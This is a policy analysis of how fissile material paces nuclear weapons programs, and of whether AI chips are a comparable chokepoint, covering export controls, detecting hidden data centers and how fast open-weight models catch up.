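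Kristensen and Korda think that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and has enough material for at least 90. Their figure of 90 fits the middle of the HEU range if each uranium warhead uses about 15 kilograms, but only the very top if each uses 25. The known enrichment plant at Yongbyon, with a capacity of 8,000 to 16,000 SWU a year, can make roughly 40 to 80 kilograms of HEU annually, enough for two or three bombs by the IAEA's benchmark. North Korea probably has at least one other plant, and in June 2026 IPFM reported on a new enrichment facility. Drawing on an IAEA report, Kristensen and Korda write that North Korea continued to expand production in 2025, probably including both enrichment and reprocessing.

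India appears to be the closest to its limit. Its 190 warheads could contain at most 3.8 kilograms of weapons plutonium each, and its HEU, enriched to between 30% and 45%, is fuel for submarines. But India also has about 10 tonnes of lower-grade plutonium set aside for its first breeder reactor, which would be enough for 2,000 warheads at 5 kilograms each. The limit therefore depends on India's choice to reserve this plutonium for power production, and no international agreement prevents it from reversing that choice.

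Pakistan has enough fissile material to expand its arsenal, despite its small plutonium stock. Even at the low end of the estimates, it has 3.9 tonnes of HEU and 410 kilograms of plutonium. At 25 kilograms of HEU or 6 kilograms of plutonium per bomb, that is enough for about 220 warheads, 50 more than it has. Kristensen and Korda count 162 Pakistani aircraft and missile launchers with nuclear roles, so a shortage of launchers may explain the size of the arsenal better than a shortage of fissile material. Pakistan was nevertheless running four plutonium production reactors at the start of 2025 and is still making HEU.

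### Countries with material to spare

Russia and the United States could build many more warheads without producing more fissile material. The United States stores nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from old weapons in Texas, about five times the number of warheads in its military stockpile. Treaties, budgets and factories have limited its arsenal, rather than a shortage of material. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces expired in February 2026. Both countries are also struggling to replace their missiles, with Russia's Sarmat more than eight years late and America's Sentinel at least four years late and 81% over its original cost.

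The United States and Russia had both promised to take some of their surplus plutonium out of military use, but this effort has stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended its program to dilute and bury the surplus and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left the two countries' plutonium disposal agreement that October.

A country can turn surplus fissile material back into weapons, as France plans to do. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its arsenal. The government has said it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s, so it does not need to reopen its production plants.

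Governments have long tried to limit their rivals' arsenals by restricting fissile material. In the 1950s the United States proposed a ban on producing it for weapons, to cap a Soviet stock that was smaller than its own. The proposal failed. The UN's disarmament conference has been considering a similar treaty since 1993. Feiveson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that Pakistan had held up the talks to gain time to build its stock. If such a treaty took effect today without covering existing stocks, it would constrain India more than Pakistan and would barely affect Russia or the United States.

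## Measuring how long a bomb takes

How long a country took to build a bomb depends on which events count as the start and the finish. Political scientists have compiled several lists of these dates to compare countries statistically. The lists mostly match on which countries have had nuclear weapons, but they often differ on when each program began and which failed efforts they include.

### When a program begins and ends

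Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divide the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon once leaders have decided to build one, and acquiring it. They analyze the dates when countries reached each stage with hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country will move to the next stage in any year. Other researchers rely on their list. PNNL, the US government laboratory whose averages Sagan distrusts, treated their categories as the "truth" when it tested a model that predicts which countries will seek weapons.

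Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, distinguish two stages, having a program and having weapons. For the five officially recognized nuclear powers, a program begins in the year the top leader authorized it. Secret programs rarely leave such a record, so for other countries a program generally begins in the year when work on large reactors, enrichment or reprocessing visibly increased. Jo and Gartzke therefore start North Korea's program in 1982, when South Korean intelligence first reported construction at Yongbyon, while Hymans starts it in 1980.

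Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists plausible alternative dates and explains where he differs from other scholars. He counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. Even these totals vary, since a summary of the paper on its co-publisher's website gives 16 launched programs.

Another dataset lists 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants that countries began building between 1939 and 2012. Thirty-one countries had at least one, and ten of these went on to build weapons. (The match with Bleek's 31 is a coincidence, since a country can explore nuclear weapons without building a plant, or build a plant to fuel civilian reactors.) Plants are easier to date than secret decisions, and each entry required at least two independent sources. But the list includes laboratories that could separate only tiny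 amounts of plutonium, such as Yugoslavia's, so a country on it was not necessarily close to having enough material for a bomb.

India shows how much the codings can disagree. Hymans, who takes most of his dates from Singh and Way, counts one project from 1964 to the 1974 test. Jo and Gartzke count a program in 1964–65, none from 1966 to 1971, and a new one from 1972. They treat the scientists' work at Trombay in between as unauthorized. They also date India's possession of weapons to 1988, when it had components it could assemble quickly, rather than to the 1974 test.

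| Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972, Gandhi approves a device | 1974, first test | 2 |
| 1964, Shastri approves research on explosives | 1974, first test | 10 |
| 1972 | 1988, components ready for quick assembly | 16 |
| 1964 | 1988 | 24 |

The two-year figure would mislead a forecaster most, because by 1972 India had already been separating plutonium for eight years and had finished the basic design of its device.

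### The slowdown since 1970

Hymans (2012) argues in *Botching the Bomb* that nuclear weapons projects have become slower and more likely to fail. He counts 17 projects whose top leaders had committed themselves to making a bomb. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, in about 17 years on average (5 for South Africa, 18 for Pakistan and 29 for North Korea). Six gave up, and Iran's project was unresolved.

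Hymans blames the slowdown on bad management, which he traces to weak state institutions. Specialists work best when their superiors respect their judgment, and he argues that the early nuclear powers, even Stalin's Soviet Union, gave their scientists enough autonomy. Many later rulers interfered. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team when the first machine would run. The scientist expected to need two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. Hymans thinks China succeeded because Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge, shielded the experts from Mao. Poverty is a weaker explanation, since Hymans's figures in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* show that income per person at the start of each project averaged $5,520 in countries that failed and $3,773 in those that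 succeeded.

### What the averages leave out

The averages of seven and 17 years cover only projects that succeeded. In Hymans's data, the six abandoned projects lasted between 6 and 33 years, and Iran's had already lasted 26. One way to include them is to divide the total years countries spent trying by the number of successes. The seven early projects took 53 years in all, or about eight per success, and the ten later ones took 159, or 53 per success. By this measure projects became about seven times slower, compared with a little over twice by the simple averages. But the calculation assumes that every country was trying throughout, and Libya, which accounts for 33 of the years, worked only on and off. Hazard models are better than simple averages because they also take account of unfinished programs.

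Averages for particular technologies have the same weakness. The PNNL figures that Sagan reproduces give calutrons an average of three years to significant output. Only one of the 11 countries interested in calutrons succeeded, almost certainly the United States in wartime, so the average reflects a single unusual case and excludes Iraq, which spent most of the 1980s on calutrons. The 14-year average for centrifuges covers only the seven countries that succeeded, out of 18 that were interested.

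The success rate also depends on which failures a researcher counts. Jo and Gartzke include programs in Germany, Japan, Sweden, Taiwan and Yugoslavia that began before 1970 and produced no bomb. Germany and Japan stopped because they lost the war. Seven of the 12 early programs on Jo and Gartzke's list succeeded, as did three of the nine that began after 1970. The success rate therefore fell from 58% to 33%, whereas on Hymans's list it fell from 100% to 30%. Hymans calls several of the early failures mere explorations and says that other lists show the same basic trends. Jo and Gartzke's list does show a decline, but a smaller one.

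### Dates chosen with hindsight

Researchers usually know how a program ended before they decide when it began. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, but Singh and Way classed the effort as exploration. Hymans suspects they did so because it failed, and he counts it as a full project. If researchers downgrade programs for failing, the list loses failures and the measured success rate rises.

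Researchers studying a successful program can be tempted to look back from the test for a founding decision. Hymans, like Jo and Gartzke, dates the start of the French program to a December 1954 meeting that led to no formal cabinet decision. If France had stopped there, researchers might well have called the effort an exploration. Other reasonable starting dates put the time to the French test anywhere from 22 to 91 months. Accounts can differ even on the date of a documented meeting. Jo and Gartzke put Mao's approval of a Chinese bomb program in January 1956, a year later than most accounts do.

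Jo and Gartzke's rule for secret programs can also make material production seem to take nearly all of a program's time, even when it did not. If a program is treated as beginning only when plant construction becomes visible, any earlier planning or weapon research is not counted.

Finish dates matter less for Hymans's result. His 15 years for Israel imply a finish in 1973, but participants say that Israel assembled its first devices in 1967. He dates North Korea's success to its second test, in 2009, because the first, in 2006, largely failed. If Israel's date moves to 1967, North Korea's to 2006, and Pakistan's to 1986, when it probably had enough of its own HEU, the early average falls from 7.6 years to 6.7 and the later one from 17 to 15. The slowdown remains, although three projects that took 5, 14 and 26 years are a poor basis for predicting how long a fourth would take.

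Hindsight may also bias the explanation. Hymans acknowledges that the quality of state institutions is hard to measure, and analysts may be inclined to credit good management whenever a bomb arrived early. Maoist China would have looked like a poor candidate for a fast program in advance. Sagan raises a related difficulty with Iraq. In 1991 its program turned out to be much closer to a bomb than the CIA had thought, despite the regime's corruption and culture of fear. This does not refute Hymans, since a badly run program could still be ahead of a low estimate.

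According to *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan 2009), researchers seldom check whether their results hold under other plausible dates. Countries also differ in how fast they want to go. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017) distinguishes four approaches: hedging, sprinting, hiding, and sheltered pursuit, in which a country relies on a powerful state's protection. A hedging government may deliberately stop short of a bomb, so the years it spends are a poor measure of technical difficulty. Montgomery thinks weak motivation kept several countries, including Japan and Sweden, at the exploration stage.

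### A schedule of 200 tasks

Another approach is to estimate the time from the tasks a project requires. In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) built a critical-path model with about 200 tasks and 600 links showing which tasks must wait for others. Each task has a normal duration and a shorter one that costs more. A computer chooses among three enrichment methods and finds the fastest schedule that the country's money, energy, materials and labor allow.

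The imaginary country has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, works in secret, and already has uranium ore concentrate. It chooses HEU because it would struggle to hide a reactor, and it chooses the simplest type of bomb because that type needs no test explosion. It aims for six weapons a year. Harney and colleagues estimate that this would take 300 kilograms of HEU, or 50 kilograms per weapon, which is about twice the IAEA's benchmark. Producing the 300 kilograms needs roughly 60,000 SWU a year.

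| What the country starts with | Weeks to first weapons | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Ore concentrate and a $190 million budget | 338 | 6.5 |
| Ore concentrate and twice the resources | 260 | 5 |
| Uranium gas and a prototype centrifuge process | 216 | 4.2 |
| 300 kilograms of stolen HEU | 208 | 4 |

Doubling every resource saves less than a quarter of the time, because each task has a minimum duration that extra resources cannot shorten. The method also shows where an embargo would work. Even with stolen HEU, the country needs one specialized item whose delivery has 24 weeks of slack, so an embargo on that item delays the bomb only if it holds up delivery for more than 24 weeks.

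In the last row of the table, a country with stolen HEU needs no enrichment but still takes 208 of the original 338 weeks. This counts against the view that a country with the material practically has the bomb. Material remains the pacing item in the first case, but the weapon work can slip by at most 130 weeks, or two and a half years, before it delays the bomb. A country with a centrifuge prototype finishes only eight weeks after one with stolen HEU. For such a country, a small delay in either the material or the weapon work could decide which is ready last.

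Sagan points out that these estimates, like Wohlstetter's, assume American competence and so are too short for many countries. They are also too long for a government in a hurry, because they assume American caution. The schedule allows 40 weeks to finalize the weapon's design and 24 weeks to build a mock-up to check that it fits its delivery vehicle. The model also assumes that the country has not secretly done most of this work before its HEU is ready, though a government expecting to wait for material probably would have.

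The model probably underestimates the time needed to make material by more than it underestimates the time needed for weapon work. In the 338-week schedule, the country picks aerodynamic enrichment, a rarely used method. Of the three countries in PNNL's figures that were interested in it, one succeeded, and that country took 18 years to reach significant output, nearly three times as long as the model's whole project. Iraq's unsuccessful program cost over five times the model's budget.

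The 208-week estimate is for a batch of six deliverable weapons. Wohlstetter's team allowed one year for a single device when a country already had the material, and Albright thought Iraq could have built one in less time. No country is known to have started with stolen HEU, so none of these estimates can be checked against a real case. If the shorter estimates are right, producing the material takes up a larger share of the schedule than Harney and colleagues found.

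### Eight first bombs compared

The dates below are for each country's first test or, for Israel, the first devices it reportedly assembled. The gap is the time from when a country had enough fissile material for one bomb to that date.

| Country | Decision to build a bomb | First plant begun | Enough material | First test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 1942 | February 1943 | early July 1945 | July 1945 | 2 weeks or less |
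| Soviet Union | August 1945 | about the end of 1946 | April–August 1949 | August 1949 | under 4½ months |
| Britain | January 1947 | September 1947 | about 1 August 1952 | October 1952 | 2 months |
| France | December 1954 | 1953–1955 | about July 1959 | February 1960 | 7 months |
| China | January 1955 | spring 1958 | March–May 1964 | October 1964 | 5–7 months |
| Israel | 1957 | 1957 or 1958 | 1966 or early 1967 | none; devices in May–June 1967 | at most 17 months |
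| India | September 1972 | after April 1956 | mid-1966 to early 1967 | May 1974 | 7–8 years |
| Pakistan | January 1972 | after about 1975 | about 1986 | May 1998 | 12 years |

For the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, nearly nine-tenths or more of the time between the decision to build a bomb and the first test had passed before there was enough fissile material for a weapon. None of them then took years to finish a device.

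The short gaps do not show how long the weapon work would have taken on its own, because every program did it alongside material production. The two long gaps, for India and Pakistan, mostly reflect politics, since neither government was in a hurry to test. Five of the eight countries tested within seven months, but these two raise the average gap to nearly three years, which does not describe any of the eight well.

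North Korea's program is harder to reconcile with the claim that material sets the pace. Sagan notes that North Korea removed used fuel containing plutonium from its Yongbyon reactor in 1989, 1990 and 1991. American intelligence agencies assumed the weapon was easy to make, and by the 1990s they credited North Korea with one or two bombs. The failure of the 2006 test persuaded Hymans that North Korea had not had a working weapon. If it had enough plutonium in the early 1990s, it needed at least 15 more years to make a working bomb. But North Korea officially gave up its program in a 1994 agreement with the United States, and outsiders do not know how much weapon work it did in the following years.

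India's case is enough to show that a country with the material will not necessarily have a bomb soon, but a handful of cases is a much weaker basis for prediction. Suppose that each new program had a 45% chance of a long wait between material and bomb, even when its government was in a hurry. Five programs in a row would still avoid a long wait about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five short gaps in the table therefore do not rule out that long waits are fairly common.

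That calculation wrongly treats the five programs as independent. Sagan observes that every nuclear power has received some outside help, so no country's record shows how long a program would take without it.

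## The comparison between AI chips and fissile material

The idea that material sets the pace of a weapons program has also entered debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train an AI model by using specialized chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust billions of numerical settings, called weights. The computing power this takes, known as compute, is expensive and depends on a few chip suppliers, whereas training methods spread quickly. Many people who want to control AI therefore compare the chips to enriched uranium. According to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), analysts have likened AI to at least fifty things, but the nuclear comparison has prevailed.

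If the comparison holds, chips are the pacing item for a latecomer trying to match the leading AI developers, and a government that withheld chips could control how long catching up takes.

### Chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most careful version of the comparison. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy, but chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Large data centers are also easy to spot, officials can count chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

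In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Factories turn raw materials into chips, which process data in a data center much as centrifuges enrich gas in an enrichment plant. The trained model may or may not be capable enough to be dangerous, just as an enrichment plant can make either reactor fuel or HEU.

Others compare chips to the uranium itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium," on the grounds that compute largely determines what a model can do, as the quantity of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. This comparison is less accurate because a chip can train many models, as a centrifuge can enrich many batches of uranium, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. If the chip corresponds to the centrifuge, however, then the trained model, a computer file, corresponds to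 HEU.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that chips are easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build restrictions into them. A chip could, for example, connect only to chips on an approved list.

The comparison is also part of a commercial dispute. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for the AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Harvey (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Jensen Huang, who then ran the chip company Nvidia. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said that China could make chips itself. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese rivals lack chips,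 and Nvidia benefits from selling chips, so neither company's view is good evidence by itself.

### The copying problem

Sastry and colleagues accept that the analogy has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so border guards and inspectors cannot detect them the way they detect uranium and plutonium. A capable model also has many more uses than enriched uranium. Their most serious reservation is that nothing in nuclear history resembles the release of a model's weights.

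A country with a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material, as the Soviet Union and Libya found. But someone who obtains a model's weights has the finished product, and running a model takes much less compute than training it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

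Someone who copies a trained model still needs compute to run it, and running thousands of copies at once requires chips for all of them. Training a model resembles making the material for a first bomb, while running many copies resembles building up an arsenal. Copying a model removes the wait for training but not the wait for enough chips to run it at scale. How much that helps depends on the purpose, since one copy may be enough to answer a dangerous question but not to automate a large research program.

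### The critics

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. A supplier cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the item elsewhere, but smugglers already move advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies can eventually learn to make them. Slightly older chips are still very useful, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have.

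Governments are less able to withhold fissile material than the first part of this argument implies. Pakistan and North Korea made their own, and Kemp thinks that nearly any country could build basic centrifuges. Chips may be harder to make than centrifuges, which may strengthen the case for controlling chips.

The argument about algorithms is stronger. Centrifuges made each SWU much cheaper than gaseous diffusion had, just as newer chips make each arithmetic operation cheaper. But a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium still takes the same number of SWU, unless the enricher uses more natural uranium. In AI, better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given ability, so the cost falls for two reasons.

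Horowitz also argues that nuclear weapons have all-or-nothing value. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful. Patel accepts nearly the same premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He told Huang that there is no threshold number of chips, because any additional compute helps a rival train a better model and run more copies of it. If AI's value rises by degrees, chip controls can keep a rival behind but cannot shut it out of AI entirely. Horowitz accepts that controls buy time and asks how governments would use that time.

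The blogger thedavidsj raises a different objection in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the uranium and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose tools, so strict control would intrude on the people and companies that use them. The blogger, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to identify only the dangerous uses and concluded that there probably isn't one. The blogger still accepts some export controls and identity checks on buyers.

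Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in July 2026, defends a proposal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would register and inspect chip factories, large buyers and data centers. It compares the plan to the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without surveilling the whole population. Phones and laptops would not be controlled, because training one leading model on them would take 5–10% of all the phones and laptops in the world.

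This is a good reply as long as dangerous models need thousands of special chips. If better methods made them possible on ordinary hardware, regulators would have to abandon the controls or extend them to everyone. The plan already goes beyond registering chips, since it would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030.

### Finding hidden chips

Researchers in 2026 have looked more closely at whether governments could find all the compute that matters. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that public sources link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, and an effort to map the largest data centers located only 15% of the chips.

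Koopmanschap and Barten measure data centers in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. Satellites reliably detect sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. Such a site fits in roughly 2,000 square meters, so it uses about 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a gaseous diffusion plant and about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant. A large data center is therefore much easier to find than the centrifuge plant that Sastry and colleagues compare it to.

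Smaller sites are harder to spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. How much a small site matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, and proposals for international agreements differ widely on this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁴ operations for training one model, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes 10²⁵, and *Keep the Future Human* proposes 10²⁷.

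The table shows the estimated time a secret site would take to reach each limit. The estimates assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak, and that the chips work together without further losses.

| H100s at the site | Outward signs | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
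| 1,000 | Cooling like a hospital's | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling plant far too large for the building | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Power use of a very large factory | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

With a limit of 10²⁷, only a huge site could break the rule within a year, and satellites would normally see it. With a limit of 10²⁵, a site that satellites cannot reliably find could break it in ten months. As methods improve, regulators would have to lower the limit to keep covering the same abilities, and each reduction would make violations harder to detect.

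A government could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it technically possible to put 100,000 H100s under the sea, but training runs need constant hands-on repairs. An ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier to build and supply. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Nuclear inspectors have similar gaps in their knowledge. For example, the IAEA does not know where Iran's enriched uranium is.

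### Withholding and counting

Withholding chips works only if the buyer has no other way to get compute. Chinese companies have bought smuggled chips and rented American ones in data centers abroad. A country that pays a foreign plant to enrich its uranium has to bring the fuel home, where inspectors can check it, but a company that rents compute can download the trained model. In November 2026 the US government restricted such rentals, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December.

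Rhodium Group estimates that, with strictly enforced controls, the United States would have 17 times as much compute in 2030 as Chinese firms could use if China's chip industry grows slowly, and 5 times as much if it grows quickly. If Chinese firms could rent compute from American companies, the ratio would be 5 with slow growth and 3 with fast growth. Controls therefore make a large difference if China's chip industry grows slowly, but only a modest one if it grows quickly.

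Huang argued that the controls had sped up China's chip industry. But *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that the American decision to sell China the H200, a fairly advanced chip, eased China's chip shortage without appearing to weaken its drive to replace American technology. China seems likely to build up its own industry either way, much as it finished the Lanzhou plant after the Soviet experts left.

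Counting compute is easy in principle because H100s already have counters that track their operations. But these counters are designed for finding faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor or restrict chips and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Tamper-resistant counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread. In the meantime, governments rely on developers to report their own compute use.

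### Point by point

Comparing AI chips to fissile material can be useful despite their differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and argues that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is valuable in itself. Some of the differences affect how quickly a latecomer can catch up, and others affect only how easily governments can regulate.

| Point | Fissile material | AI compute | Affects |
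|---|---|---|---|
| Used up or reusable | Each bomb needs its own material | A chip trains many models | Catch-up |
| Better methods as a substitute | Better designs have cut the material per bomb by two or three times | Better algorithms keep cutting the operations needed | Catch-up |
| Copyable end product | No, each bomb must be built | Yes, if someone publishes or steals the weights | Catch-up |
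| Threshold | Nearly fixed | Falls for a given ability, rises for the leading models | Catch-up |
| Remote use | A buyer must take delivery | A customer can rent chips abroad | Catch-up |
| Suppliers | Many countries could build centrifuges | A few firms make the best chips | Catch-up |
| Radiation | Detectable | None | Regulation only |
| Range of uses | Mainly bombs and electricity | Very wide | Regulation only |
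| Built-in controls | Impossible | Possible, but mostly undeveloped | Regulation only |

Reuse, better algorithms, copying and renting all make catching up easier in AI than the uranium comparison implies, while the small number of suppliers makes it harder. The amount of compute required can make it easier or harder, depending on which model a latecomer wants to match. Matching today's best model next year will probably take less compute than its developer used, but matching next year's best model will probably take more. According to a figure Ansari cites, the compute used for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. A country building its first bomb does not face a rising requirement like this, because an old design still works.

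## How quickly AI developers catch up, and whether chips hold them back

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on public sale. The open-weight model came from Moonshot, a Chinese company, although the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. If compute set the pace in AI as fissile material did in the early bomb programs, one would expect Moonshot to have been much further behind. The short lag does not settle whether compute sets the pace, however, because followers can catch up in ways that need few chips.

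### How far behind the followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

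The research group Epoch AI averages over these ups and downs. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with the leading models of earlier dates, using an index that combines many tests. The average lag was four months, counting a model as having caught up if it had at least a 5% chance of being as good as the older leader. If the model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in scores gives a similar lag. It was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap is nearly seven months of progress.

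Chinese models and open-weight models overlap but are different groups, since Alibaba keeps some models closed and Amazon publishes the weights of some of its own. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American.

Lags in hacking ability tend to be longer. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with closed models on short hacking tasks and longer simulated attacks. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but well below the best American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later result for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

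| Follower | Measured by | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Best open-weight model each day | Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| Chinese models | Epoch AI | average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
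| GLM-5.2, hacking | AISI | model of June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3, hacking | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These figures probably understate the lead. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models. If, for example, Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was finished, the real lag in November would have been about four months instead of two.

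### Four ways to catch up

Followers can catch up by getting more chips, using better algorithms, training on a leader's outputs, or starting from published weights.

Chinese developers have increased their compute, but from a low base. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model in late 2024 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4-Pro in April 2026. That is about 2.3-fold growth a year, while the largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so more chips let DeepSeek match older models sooner without closing the gap in compute.

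Better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given ability. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took less than a sixth of that and scored higher on Epoch AI's index. If this pair is typical, the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. Epoch AI doubts that followers gain more than leaders from better algorithms, because ideas travel in both directions. Testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute, which favors the companies that have it.

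Training on a leader's outputs helps followers more than leaders. A follower puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, this way. For DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of its reasoning ability to other models.

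Epoch AI estimates from patchy evidence that training on a leader's outputs cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten. The method works less well for small models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, and a model of similar size trained on its outputs scored 72.6%, but a very small one scored 28.9%. A leader can block the method by keeping its best models private, which would hide and lengthen its lead.

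Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can use it without training it themselves. Those who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November got roughly the ability that Anthropic had put on sale in September. How soon such open-weight models appear depends partly on companies' decisions. Baidu began publishing weights after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba has recently leaned toward closed releases. A long lag between closed and open-weight models may therefore mean only that the companies with strong models chose not to publish them.

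### A follower with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the follower's compute stays the same, it matches the leader's present model after 2.1 years (the solution to 3ᵗ = 10). If its compute also doubles every year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year, and it matches that model after 1.3 years (6ᵗ = 10).

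Using rates from Epoch AI's estimates barely changes the result. If the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year and the follower's own compute grows 2.3-fold a year, the combined progress is 6.4-fold a year. The follower then needs about 15 months to catch up, at least twice the average lags in the table. The last two rows below assume that training on the leader's outputs cuts the compute the follower needs to a third or a fifth.

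| Compute needed falls by | Follower's compute grows by | Saving from leader's outputs | Months to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | nothing | none | 25 |
| 3× a year | 2× a year | none | 15 |
| 2.8× a year | 2.3× a year | none | 15 |
| 2.8× a year | 2.3× a year | 3× | 8 |
| 2.8× a year | 2.3× a year | 5× | 4½ |

A three- to fivefold saving would thus explain most of the observed lags, and it fits Epoch AI's guess of "several-fold". But there are two other possible explanations. A company's total compute is also used for experiments and serving customers, so the gap in any single training run may be much smaller than tenfold. Followers may also look closer than they are if they tune their models to public tests. The available figures are not enough to separate these effects.

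The simple calculation can be far off, as one pair of models shows. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025 had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index and took 4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as much. At 6.4-fold progress a year, DeepSeek should have needed more than 13 months to make up an eightfold gap, but it took three months.

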